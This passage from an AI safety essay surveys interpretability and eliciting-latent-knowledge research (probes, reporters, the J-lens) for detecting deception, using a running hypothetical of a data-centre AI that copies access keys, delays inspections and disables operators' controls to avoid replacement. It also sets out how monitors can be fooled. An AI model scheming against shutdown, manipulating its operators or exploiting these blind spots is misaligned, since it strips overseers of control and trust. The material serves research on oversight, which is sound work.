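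Ruthenis draws a similar distinction within the world model itself, between its store of concepts and a simulator that uses them to work out what would happen in imagined situations. He is less sure that people could follow the simulations, but expects they could at least see which concepts were active and how strongly. An inspector might then see that "operator", "access key" and "Monday" were active without being able to tell what the system was simulating about them.

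A sufficiently self-aware AI might also represent its own goals in its world model. People could then learn how the rest of its mind works by reading that part. Ruthenis advises against relying on this, because an AI that understood itself that well would probably be too dangerous to inspect.

His more recent *Research Agenda*, from 2025, proposes building a separate world model that people can read. He writes that neural networks may contain similarly neat structures, but that people don't know how to decipher them. He would instead compress a large body of data into the shortest description that starts from a language people already understand, such as Python. Even if this works, a readable model of the data centre would not show what the existing system intends to do there.

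### Several versions of one concept

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay points out that an AI could have several concepts that all roughly match one of ours. For example, people can be grouped by profession, nationality or political views, and each grouping helps predict different things. The data-centre system might have one representation of its operators based on their shifts and another based on how carefully they read its reports. If researchers find the first and label it "operator", they could monitor it and miss a plan that uses the second.

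Ruthenis replies that an AI would learn only the concepts it has a use for, and that a more thorough failure to converge would mean the natural abstraction hypothesis was false. But the data-centre system has a use for both versions of "operator", and both describe something real, so the inspector could be watching the wrong one even if the hypothesis is true.

Ruthenis himself describes evidence that today's models do not keep everything they know about a subject in one place. Researchers edited a language model to treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. The model did so in conversations about the tower, but did not bring up the tower in conversations about Rome. He suspects that researchers have failed to recognise the unified world model in current systems or that one only becomes useful at a higher level of ability, and that both are probably partly true. The experiment concerns a fact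 about a landmark, so it is only weak evidence about concepts like "operator". Duplicate concepts could still explain why features labelled as deception have sometimes stayed inactive while a model deceived.

Researchers can test whether a system is using a particular version of a concept by swapping in a different concept. For example, they could replace the readable "operator" with "visitor" and see whether the system stops sending that person its morning report. If it stops, it uses that version of "operator" to address reports. To find the version it would use to decide whom to avoid while copying keys, researchers would have to run the test while it was making that decision.

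### Concepts without a human counterpart

Another commenter argues that even if the hypothesis is broadly true, people can understand one of an AI's concepts only if three conditions hold. The world has to contain a natural abstraction for the concept, the AI has to learn that abstraction properly rather than a simpler approximation, and people have to be capable of understanding it. The commenter thinks these conditions are likely to hold for trees and dogs. It is less obvious that they hold for the concepts an advanced system uses to predict a company or a market.

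AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from its network that seemed to be missing from human play. They kept those that a second network could learn from examples, then showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating them. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters found better moves than before in new positions that used the same concepts.

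As with the modular-addition network, people could learn concepts they had lacked. But Schut and colleagues had already removed the concepts that another network couldn't learn, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. The grandmasters also knew that the moves were good and that the aim was to win, so they could work backwards to the idea, but an inspector who finds an unfamiliar concept in the data-centre system may not know what it is for.

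Language models learn from human writing, so they are more likely than AlphaZero to acquire human concepts. A system that learned mainly by trial and error in a data centre would be more like AlphaZero. It might develop a single concept for everything that interrupts its jobs, including power cuts, overheating and operators. This concept would be useful for scheduling, but people have no word for it. A plan to reduce interruptions could then lead the system to disable the operators' controls without representing the operators as people.

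The argument from subject matter still partly holds here. To disable those particular controls, the system has to represent where they are and how they work, and researchers might recognise those representations. They would also notice that the unnamed concept became active whenever an operator scheduled a shutdown. But they might miss that the plan was aimed at people's ability to intervene, because the system would not represent it that way.

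### The topic of a plan and its purpose

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that studying how a world model stores information would reveal the distinctions that matter most for safety. His main example is the difference between advising a person and manipulating one. Another is the difference between a clever solution and reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure people set while defeating its purpose. He argues that knowing whether a world model consists of links in a graph or some other structure would not help anyone make these distinctions.

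Someone arguing with Byrnes replied that if people understood the structure well enough, they could limit an AI to the minimum concepts it needs for its task. For many tasks, the AI would be unable to think about manipulating anyone. Byrnes answered that people are part of the environment, so a method that can learn by itself how engines work can also learn how people work. Influencing people is also useful for almost any goal. Even an AI designing a better solar cell could make faster progress by persuading people to give it more resources.

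Byrnes's objection concerns the low-level structure of a world model. A language model's training text includes many discussions of manipulation, so the model may well have a readable concept of it. But a system, like a person, can manipulate someone without classifying its actions as manipulation. The concept may also be active only because the system is checking its report for anything misleading.

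Imagine that the data-centre system tells an operator that the cooling inspection can wait until Tuesday. In one case, it predicts that the inspection would interrupt an important job and has correctly determined that the cooling is fine. In the other, it predicts that the inspection would reveal the new account before it has finished copying the keys. The concepts "operator", "inspection", "cooling" and "Tuesday" are active in both cases, and the message might even be true in both. The second case is manipulation because of the system's reason for sending the message.

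The second case does involve an extra topic, the access keys. An inspector who noticed "access key" during a decision about cooling would have good reason to investigate. But the system may also be responsible for changing the keys that week, which would be an innocent explanation.

A list of active concepts also leaves out how they fit together. "Prevent", "operator", "shut down" and "system" would all be active whether the plan was to prevent the operators from shutting down the system or to prevent an accidental shutdown of the system while the operators were working. To tell the two apart, researchers have to read who is doing what to whom.

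Researchers could read every concept correctly, and even complete sentences, and still not know which outcomes the system was trying to bring about. Suppose they read "if the inspection is late, nobody will find the copied keys". A system looking for security weaknesses might represent this in order to warn the operators, while for a system trying to keep the keys it would be a reason to delay the inspection. When a commenter objected that two agents could share all their concepts and have very different purposes, Ruthenis agreed that having a concept is different from caring about it, since knowing what a paperclip is does not make anyone want to fill the world with them. Byrnes similarly sees the main danger in an AI treating something in its world model as desirable when it shouldn't.

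Asking a reporter whether the message is manipulative may not solve this either, because the reporter could have learned to imitate human judgement instead of reporting what the system's world model contains.

The argument from subject matter therefore gives a fairly good reason to expect a plan's topics to be readable, but a much weaker reason to expect its purpose to be readable. How useful the topics are for detecting deception depends on the system's job. A controller that only adjusts fans doesn't need to represent what anyone believes. If researchers could reliably read representations of people's beliefs and never found one active in the controller, that would be good evidence that it was not planning to deceive anyone. The data-centre system, however, writes a report for people every morning, so it has to represent what they know and expect, whether or not it is honest with them.

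## Could checking predicted consequences replace reading the plan?

Inspectors might not need to read a plan's purpose if they could find out its results. Suppose the data-centre system is about to postpone the cooling inspection. The operators could check whether it predicts that they will still be able to shut it down on Tuesday morning, and whether it predicts that anyone else will hold the access keys. If either prediction is bad, they can stop the system without understanding anything more about the plan.

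Checking predicted consequences is attractive because a takeover has to end with people losing control of something, however strange the means. A system that plans to disable its off switch, and can predict what will happen in the building, should predict that the switch won't work, even if it groups operators with power cuts as "interruptions". This approach also avoids most of the difficulty about whether a model can intend anything, because it checks predictions about the switch rather than the system's motives.

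Checking predicted consequences might even reveal that the system is disposed to form a plan later. The operators could ask on Wednesday who would control the power on Sunday if they announced a replacement on Friday. The system would have to predict its own behaviour to answer correctly.

The operators need a way to find out what the system predicts without relying on its own answers, because they can't assume those answers are honest.

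### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault is full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate, but people can watch the diamond through a camera. One component of the AI, the predictor, uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

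Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a robber, while another might let the robber take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted videos could look identical, so people would rate the two sequences equally. Extra cameras would help, but a powerful enough search might find sequences that fool those too. Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

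The predictor must somehow take the tampering into account to predict what the camera will show. This is latent knowledge, which the predictor uses but the video doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without knowing how the diamond would disappear.

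### Two reporters that fit the same data

To train a reporter, people need questions they can answer themselves. They could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious, and label what happened. They would then train the reporter to match those labels and hope it also answered correctly when a stronger AI ran the vault.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each understand the world through a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The two nets have different variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the people's net has one for where the diamond is. Training could produce either of two reporters.

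The direct translator works out the values of the variables people use from the variables the predictor uses. It looks through the points in space, finds the diamond in the robber's bag and reports that the diamond is gone. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
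|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Diamond safe | Safe | Safe |
| The robber tampers clumsily and takes the diamond | Diamond gone | Gone | Gone |
| The robber tampers undetectably and takes the diamond | Diamond safe | Gone | Safe |

The training data contain only situations like those in the top two rows, where both reporters score perfectly, so the data don't favour the translator. If people mislabelled some of these situations, the data would favour the simulator, which can copy their mistakes.

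In the data centre, a human simulator would give the operators the same answer they would have reached from their own screens. They would most need an accurate answer if the system had made the screens look normal, but in that case they couldn't rely on the simulator's reassurance.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The mapping might be fairly simple if different learners arrive at the same natural abstractions, but training could still produce the simulator.

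### Two attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case where it fails. One such case is enough to reject the strategy, because they want a method that works however training shapes the predictor. Their counterexamples therefore show that a strategy could fail, but not how likely failure is.

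One strategy improves the labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer answers "safe" and is penalized, while the direct translator answers correctly.

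The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. Its answers match every label, because a human operator can use only tricks that people can think of. But a stronger AI might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows, and this reporter's answer would still be that the diamond was safe. AI assistants could teach the operator more science, but training might still give the predictor knowledge faster than any process that has to explain it to people.

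Another strategy uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator can use facts computed earlier. Researchers could therefore penalise a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation must finish before the reporter can answer, and also for the computation it does itself. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that rips hours later. The translator can answer once the predictor has represented the theft, but the simulator also needs the later prediction of whether people will see the rip.

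In the counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, and does it so well that nobody could ever notice a theft. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it has computed whether the diamond will be safe. A reporter could save time by outputting "safe" as soon as it could establish that either the diamond would be safe or people would think so. If this shortcut ever helped in training, the penalty would favour it over honest translation.

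The report contains a counterexample to each of its strategies, but Christiano still gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible. Christiano and colleagues thought penalizing computation was more promising than improving the labels, because they couldn't rule out that, for some set of questions, translating would take less computation than simulating a person.

### Why narrow questions might be enough

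The reporter would only have to answer questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what had happened. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation, and they think it may be enough even for very powerful AI. People can leave the hard questions about what they want until later if an AI keeps them safe and gives them room to become wiser. And as long as things are going well, the question of whether people are alive and healthy has a clear answer.

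The reporter has to distinguish whether a reassuring picture has the ordinary explanation or some other one. If people look healthy on camera, the ordinary explanation is that they are healthy and the camera works. But the camera could be pointing at a film, the people could be actors, or tiny machines could be controlling their nerves. The reporter only needs to flag when the ordinary explanation is wrong, without describing the alternative.

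The report proposes evaluating long-term plans through a chain of short judgements, so that nobody has to judge the distant future using today's concepts. A person uses the reporter to find out what would happen to them over the next 24 hours in many possible futures, then picks the future version of themselves, or another person, whom they would most trust to decide next. That person picks someone in turn, and so on. The AI chooses its action by predicting what the last person in the chain would think of the results.

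This would protect the operators in the data centre only if researchers could locate the relevant variables. "The operators can shut the system down" may be harder to locate than "the diamond is in the room", because it concerns what would happen if they tried. A predictor that correctly predicts nobody will press the switch might never compute what pressing it would do. Christiano and colleagues also say it is unclear whether people could ask for all the conditional predictions that their proposal needs. The AI they imagine chooses actions by predicting the results, but a language model that had picked up a habit of postponing inspections might not have predicted anything about Tuesday. And if the model held a false belief about what would happen, even a perfect translator would mislead people by reporting that belief accurately.

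The harm must also reach those variables within the period predicted. If the system copies the keys on Monday and uses them a year later, it can truthfully predict that the operators will be safe on Tuesday. Judging each day in turn helps only if someone notices the loss in time. If the operators lost control of 1% of their remaining machines each day, no single day would look alarming, but after a year they would control less than 3% of the original number. Comparing each day with a fixed starting point would reveal this, but only for things somebody had thought to count. The operators could also ask whether the keys had been copied, but they would then be guessing at the plan again.

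The people consulted must not have been manipulated, and narrow questions can't establish this. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advert and, five years later, decides to devote their life to making paperclips. That person sees nothing wrong with any 24-hour period in between. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing many possible futures that would have looked equally good beforehand. If the person comes to love paperclips only in the future that contains this particular advert, the AI shouldn't give that preference much weight.

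This comparison can also go wrong. If people reason normally only in the kind of air they are used to and slowly go mad in most other mixtures, sanity would look unusual in a comparison of futures with many kinds of air. Christiano and colleagues therefore want the AI to give extra weight to conditions similar to the ones people are adapted to. They also want the people judging a future to be different from the people in it, so that the AI gains nothing by making that future's inhabitants easy to please.

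### Making the teacher's answers true

An objection from logic is that a translator can fit the teacher's answers without tracking what the predictor knows. A sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which gives each word something to refer to, and the same sentences can be true under many interpretations. Here the teacher's answers are the sentences, and the predictor's internal variables are the things the words could refer to. Training rewards any interpretation that makes the answers true, even one in which "diamond" refers to the predictor's representation of eggs.

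Suppose a predictor has a billion yes-or-no variables that behave like independent coin flips, and a teacher has said whether the diamond was present in 20 situations. Each variable has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 answers, so around 950 of them will match by luck. With 40 answers, probably none will. But a reporter can also combine variables. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that tests whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. A billion variables form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and testing each pair for equality would produce around 450,000 tests that match all 40 answers by luck.

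More answers and a preference for simple rules would eliminate most lucky matches, but they might not eliminate a reporter that constructs interpretations to fit the expected answers. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians know procedures for constructing one. A reporter could learn to choose, for each question, an interpretation that makes the teacher's likely answer true. It would technically be translating the predictor's variables, but people would learn only what they already believed. The theorem makes this strategy conceivable but doesn't show that training would find it, because a logician can choose the objects the sentences describe, while a reporter has to use the finite collection inside the predictor.

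To rule it out, researchers need something other than the teacher's answers about the vault to determine what the words refer to. For example, they could train the reporter on specialists' interpretations of particular parts of the network, or follow each concept from the point in training where it first appears. Both methods involve reading the network, which checking consequences was meant to avoid, but researchers might need to read only the part that represents the outcomes they care about.

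### What the 2026 proof establishes

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formally define the problem using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show how the variables in a situation affect one another, what an AI can observe before it decides, and what it is rewarded for. A variable is latent for the developers if they can't observe it directly.

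They distinguish a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which reports the AI's own best guess. If the question is about a variable Y, the answer y is honest when, for every other possible value y′:

P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the AI observes)

These probabilities come from the AI's own model of the world. Suppose a weather AI learns that its wind gauge has jammed at zero. Its honest answer about the wind is its best guess from the temperature, the rainfall and what it knows about the usual weather, even if that guess is wrong.

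Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an AI that gives whatever answer its evaluator believes. The evaluator may be a person or an automated check, so this generalises the human simulator. They prove three main results:

- An AI that is capable enough and has enough information about a variable is honest exactly when it is truthful. This suggests that rewarding correct answers could be a good way to train honesty.
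- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI will be an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training strategy has no preference among robustly capable AIs.

The result about mistakes in training follows almost directly from the definitions. A robustly capable AI is one that earns the highest possible reward in every situation, and the evaluator rewards answers that match its own opinion.

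The result about flawless training is closer to the hope behind Christiano and colleagues' original strategy, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out being certain of getting an honest AI, but getting one could still be highly probable. It also doesn't apply to strategies, such as a penalty for waiting too long, that favour one kind of AI over another when both do equally well in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback.

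The result is also stronger than it looks, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. The evaluation simulator is therefore possible even when translation is trivial. An AI that shared all of its developers' concepts could still learn to tell them what they would believe.

### Alice and Bob

Experiments can test which kind of answer a reporter tends to learn. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used probes as simple reporters. They trained each of eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which produced 96 "quirky" models. These answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, but made systematic errors when it contained Bob, such as accepting a sum if its first digit was one too high, or placing a city in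 the northern hemisphere if it lay east of Greenwich.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer was also the answer the model would give, so a probe could have learned to detect either. They scored the probes using AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every false example above every true one.

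They then calculated how much of the difference between Bob's untruthful answers and Alice's truthful ones each probe recovered:

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor came from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained to predict Alice's. The best method compared the model's activations when the same question was followed by the true answer and by the false one. It recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, so its probes had mostly learned to detect the correct answer rather than the model's next output.

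People can label only the questions they can check, so Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions.

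The probes worked best in the middle layers, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as in the best layer, which didn't require any of Bob's answers. This resembles the vault strategy of favouring reporters that read the predictor early, and it helped in these models.

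But the quirky models only roughly imitate deception. Several sets of questions ask what Bob thinks, so a model could give a wrong answer about a city while correctly describing Bob's belief. The models also had no incentive to conceal the correct answers, and most of the training changed them only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues retrained the whole network, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

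Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require a truthful reporter. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the vault report, suggests detecting when a familiar prediction comes about in an unfamiliar way. The camera normally shows a diamond because a diamond is there, so if the AI predicts the same picture for another reason, that should raise an alarm. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on other questions departed from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

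Some of that signal may have come from Bob's name, which appeared only in the prompts the detector was meant to flag. But it was less accurate on three sets of questions where the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, so it was probably responding to more than the name. Operators would still have to decide how unusual a night must be before they investigate it, and honest behaviour can also be unusual.

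### Later tests of truth probes

Later studies reached mixed conclusions about how well such probes generalise. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and that combining them didn't make them generalise reliably. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), earlier researchers had found that training on more than 40 varied datasets helped, but that some classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements they had learned.

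*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had better results. Probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of those statements and on short questions. But language models learn from human writing, so the probes may partly detect what people widely believe. This is close to the human simulator problem. Short factual questions are a poor test for that problem because the accepted answer is usually true.

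Other researchers have tried to recover knowledge that appears nowhere in the text. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompts nor the training data. They recovered it both with interpretability tools and with methods that didn't look inside the model. But they knew they were looking for a single word, which is far easier than looking for an unspecified harm. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, instead of using an external decoder. If that persona learned only from answers people could check, it too could learn to say what people would believe.

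*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of the two-reporter problem in a probe. In a simple game, a language model reads in its prompt whether a flag is 0 or 1, and should report the value correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true value from the answer the game calls for, because the two are always the same in those conversations. In conversations with rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for one is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

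Jayabahu rewarded a version of Gemma, Google's open model, for playing this way until it answered every test question from a rival falsely. The probe trained on allies then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value, which means it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true value. The ally-trained probe's score now followed the prescribed lie.

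Jayabahu's test on Llama, Meta's open model, is more troubling for anyone who relies on a validated probe. It compared a probe trained on one version of the instructions with a probe trained on a second version. Both were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies under the second version, so no test on those conversations had shown which probe would fail with rivals. In conversations with rivals under the same instructions, their AUROCs for the true value were 0.986 and 0.080.

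The game is much simpler than predicting a takeover. The prompt states the answer, so the successful probes may only have detected a copy of it, and when models had to infer the answer, none of them deceived reliably. The probe trained on both honest and deceptive conversations also had about twice as many examples, and its training data included the true answers for conversations in which the model deceived. The data-centre operators could train a probe on mornings when they knew the system's report was honest, but to include dishonest mornings they would already have to know which reports were false.

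## Does complex planning have to pass through readable representations?

If every complicated plan had to pass through one part of the network, and the operators could read that part directly, they could watch it each night for anything that resembled a plan. They would not have to train a probe to recognise deception first, so they would not need examples of mornings when the model was dishonest.

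Suppose the data-centre system learns that it will be replaced on Monday and starts working out how to prevent this. It has to combine this news with the operators' shifts, the location of the access keys and the contents of the audit log, and different circuits in the network may handle each of these. If 100 circuits each used their own format and sent their results to all the others, the network would need 100 × 99 = 9,900 translations. With a common format it would need only 200, because each circuit would need one translation into the format and one out of it.

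Training could build a private connection for something the system does often, but probably not for a situation that never arose during training. A complicated plan for a new situation should therefore appear in the common format, even if most of the network's processing never does. Ruthenis gave a similar reason for expecting an AI to store its world model consistently.

This helps an inspector only if such a format exists, plans depend on it and people can read it. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic present evidence on all three conditions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain's specialised processes work mostly in isolation and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they can all read. They take no position on whether Claude experiences anything, and the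 answer doesn't affect whether finding no deception or takeover plans in the readable part rules them out elsewhere.

The common format they found consists largely of words Claude could say. They suggest this is because a language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to its vocabulary needs little translation. They predict that models able to generate images could also develop a visual component. By the same reasoning, a system that mostly sent signals to pumps and switches might have a workspace that is harder to read as words.

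### The Jacobian lens

To find these representations, Gurnee and colleagues measure which words a small change in an activation would make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the model's final layer changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly. They compute it for 1,000 passages of text and take the average:

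J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all passages and all positions t′ ≥ t

Here, h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t. In a single passage, an activation might make "Monday" more likely only because the next sentence quotes a calendar. Averaging over many passages removes most such coincidences and leaves the words that the activation generally disposes the model to say if the occasion arises.

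Researchers can then translate any activation into a ranked list of tokens:

readout = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

The model uses the matrix W to turn its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The norm step rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and works well only in later layers. Another, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps.

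The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives each token its own direction at every layer. There are more of these directions than the activation has dimensions, so researchers could reproduce almost any activation by combining enough of them. The J-space includes only what a few of them can reproduce:

activation = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ + remainder, where no a is negative and k is at most about 25

Each v is the direction for one token, and each a is how strongly that token is present. Beyond about 25 directions, adding another typically improves the match no more than a random direction would. With all 25, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain.

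Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any moment, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole category appeared, including animals in the list that Claude had not yet read.

The lens's readings make sense only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there. The last few layers mainly represent the next token.

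Outside researchers have reproduced the basic readings on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives a small example, and Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, cite a replication on Qwen3.6-27B. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies a version of the lens to a model that handles images as well as text. The difference between early and late layers was visible even when the lens was computed from a single prompt, and 100 prompts gave nearly the same pattern as 1,000. These results suggest that the method is stable, but not that reasoning depends on the representations the lens reads.

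Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from experts the company invited. One response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), describes several rounds of exchanges with one of the original paper's authors. Anthropic was still revising that paper at the time, partly in response to their queries, so their commentary is closer to peer review than to an independent test.

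### Does reasoning depend on the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues tried more swaps like the one from spider to ant, which changed the answer from 8 legs to 6. They used 50 two-hop questions, which have one unspoken intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for each of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Claude seems to use an intermediate concept, such as "spider", before it has worked out the answer. Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer, and the first took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the "spider" swap didn't just replace one answer with another, as it would if the direction for "spider" already contained the answer "8". The researchers also replaced "France" with "China" in several questions, and Claude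 gave China's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) shows why it matters whether the information passed between parts of a network already contains the answer. Suppose one part stores who is holding a football, and another stores where each person is. If someone asks where the football is, the first part might send the holder's name, which the second would use to look up the location. Or the first part might somehow send the location itself, which the second would only pass on. Cutting the connection would ruin the answer in both cases.

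The test replaces the message with one from a different situation, chosen so that each possibility predicts a different answer. Suppose that in the original situation Jeff has the football in the room and Bill is in the hospital, while the new message comes from a situation where Bill has the football in the kitchen. A network that ignores the new message will answer "room", one that passes on the message's answer will answer "kitchen", and one that combines the message with its own knowledge of where Bill is will answer "hospital". When the test was applied to two small networks that differed only in their training data, it showed that one passed on answers and the other combined information. Accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap had given the same results for both networks.

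If the J-space only passed on finished answers, the data-centre operators might read "copy" and "key" there without seeing any of the reasoning that led to them. He and Wu mostly tested small networks they had built for the purpose, not the J-space. The "France" swaps and the difference in timing suggest that later parts of Claude compute with what is in the J-space, though neither separates the possibilities as clearly as He and Wu's test.

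An inspector also needs to know what the rest of the activation can do. For 90 two-hop questions, Gurnee and colleagues found the average activation associated with each intermediate concept and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10% to 15% of its variance. They then swapped each part separately:

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
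|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept held fixed in the J-space | 6% |

Later layers might have produced the 28% either by computing the answer directly from the remainder, or by detecting the new concept in the remainder and writing it into the J-space, which then produced the answer. Someone reading the J-space would miss only the first process, because in the second the new word would appear there before the answer did.

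To separate these possibilities, Gurnee and colleagues kept the relevant J-space values at what they had been before the swap, which stopped later layers from writing the new concept there. The effect fell from 28% to 6%, so nearly four-fifths of it had passed through the J-space. Without this step, the remainder would have seemed able to do the reasoning alone in more than a quarter of cases.

But the 6% could be too high or too low as an estimate of what the remainder can do alone. The researchers fixed only the values for words connected with the intermediate concept, so other words in the J-space may have carried some of the effect, which would make 6% an overestimate. They also held those values at their original level instead of emptying them. If the original concept was China and the remainder now represented France, the J-space still represented China. The 6% is therefore the rate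 at which the remainder overrode a conflicting J-space, and the rate might be higher without that conflict. The sample is also small. Six per cent of 90 questions is about five, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

Other tasks can give the opposite result. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model accepted rather than rejected 47% of the time. Swapping the J-space part of the activation left that rate between 45% and 47%, whether the part contained 5 directions or 200. Swapping only the remainder reduced it to zero, as did swapping the whole activation. A random change of the same size in the remainder reduced it only to 35%, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. At that point in the text, the lens showed words such as "but" and "instead". An inspector reading them would have missed the representation that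 decided the outcome, which was in the remainder.

Probes and sparse autoencoders can read some of the remainder. Gurnee and colleagues think the J-lens captures the model's real workspace only approximately. In the early part of the band, later layers amplified some sparse autoencoder features more strongly than they amplified J-lens directions. Better tools might therefore make some of the remaining effect readable.

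### What Claude can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in languages such as Spanish without naming the language, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language it was, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The name of the language was about equally visible in the J-space during all these tasks, although only some of them depended on it.

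An inspector would at least have seen the language there. When Claude continues a text whose lines break at a fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters are in each line, but no numbers appeared in the J-space while it did so. A swap that would have replaced any number in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked Claude how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

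Gurnee and colleagues call processing "automatic" if it doesn't depend on the J-space and "flexible" if it does. Character counting shows that automatic processing can be fairly sophisticated. It also shows that a model may use information without putting it in the J-space, then put it there when a question requires it. The operators could therefore ask the data-centre system about something and read the J-space as it answers, but they would have to think of the question.

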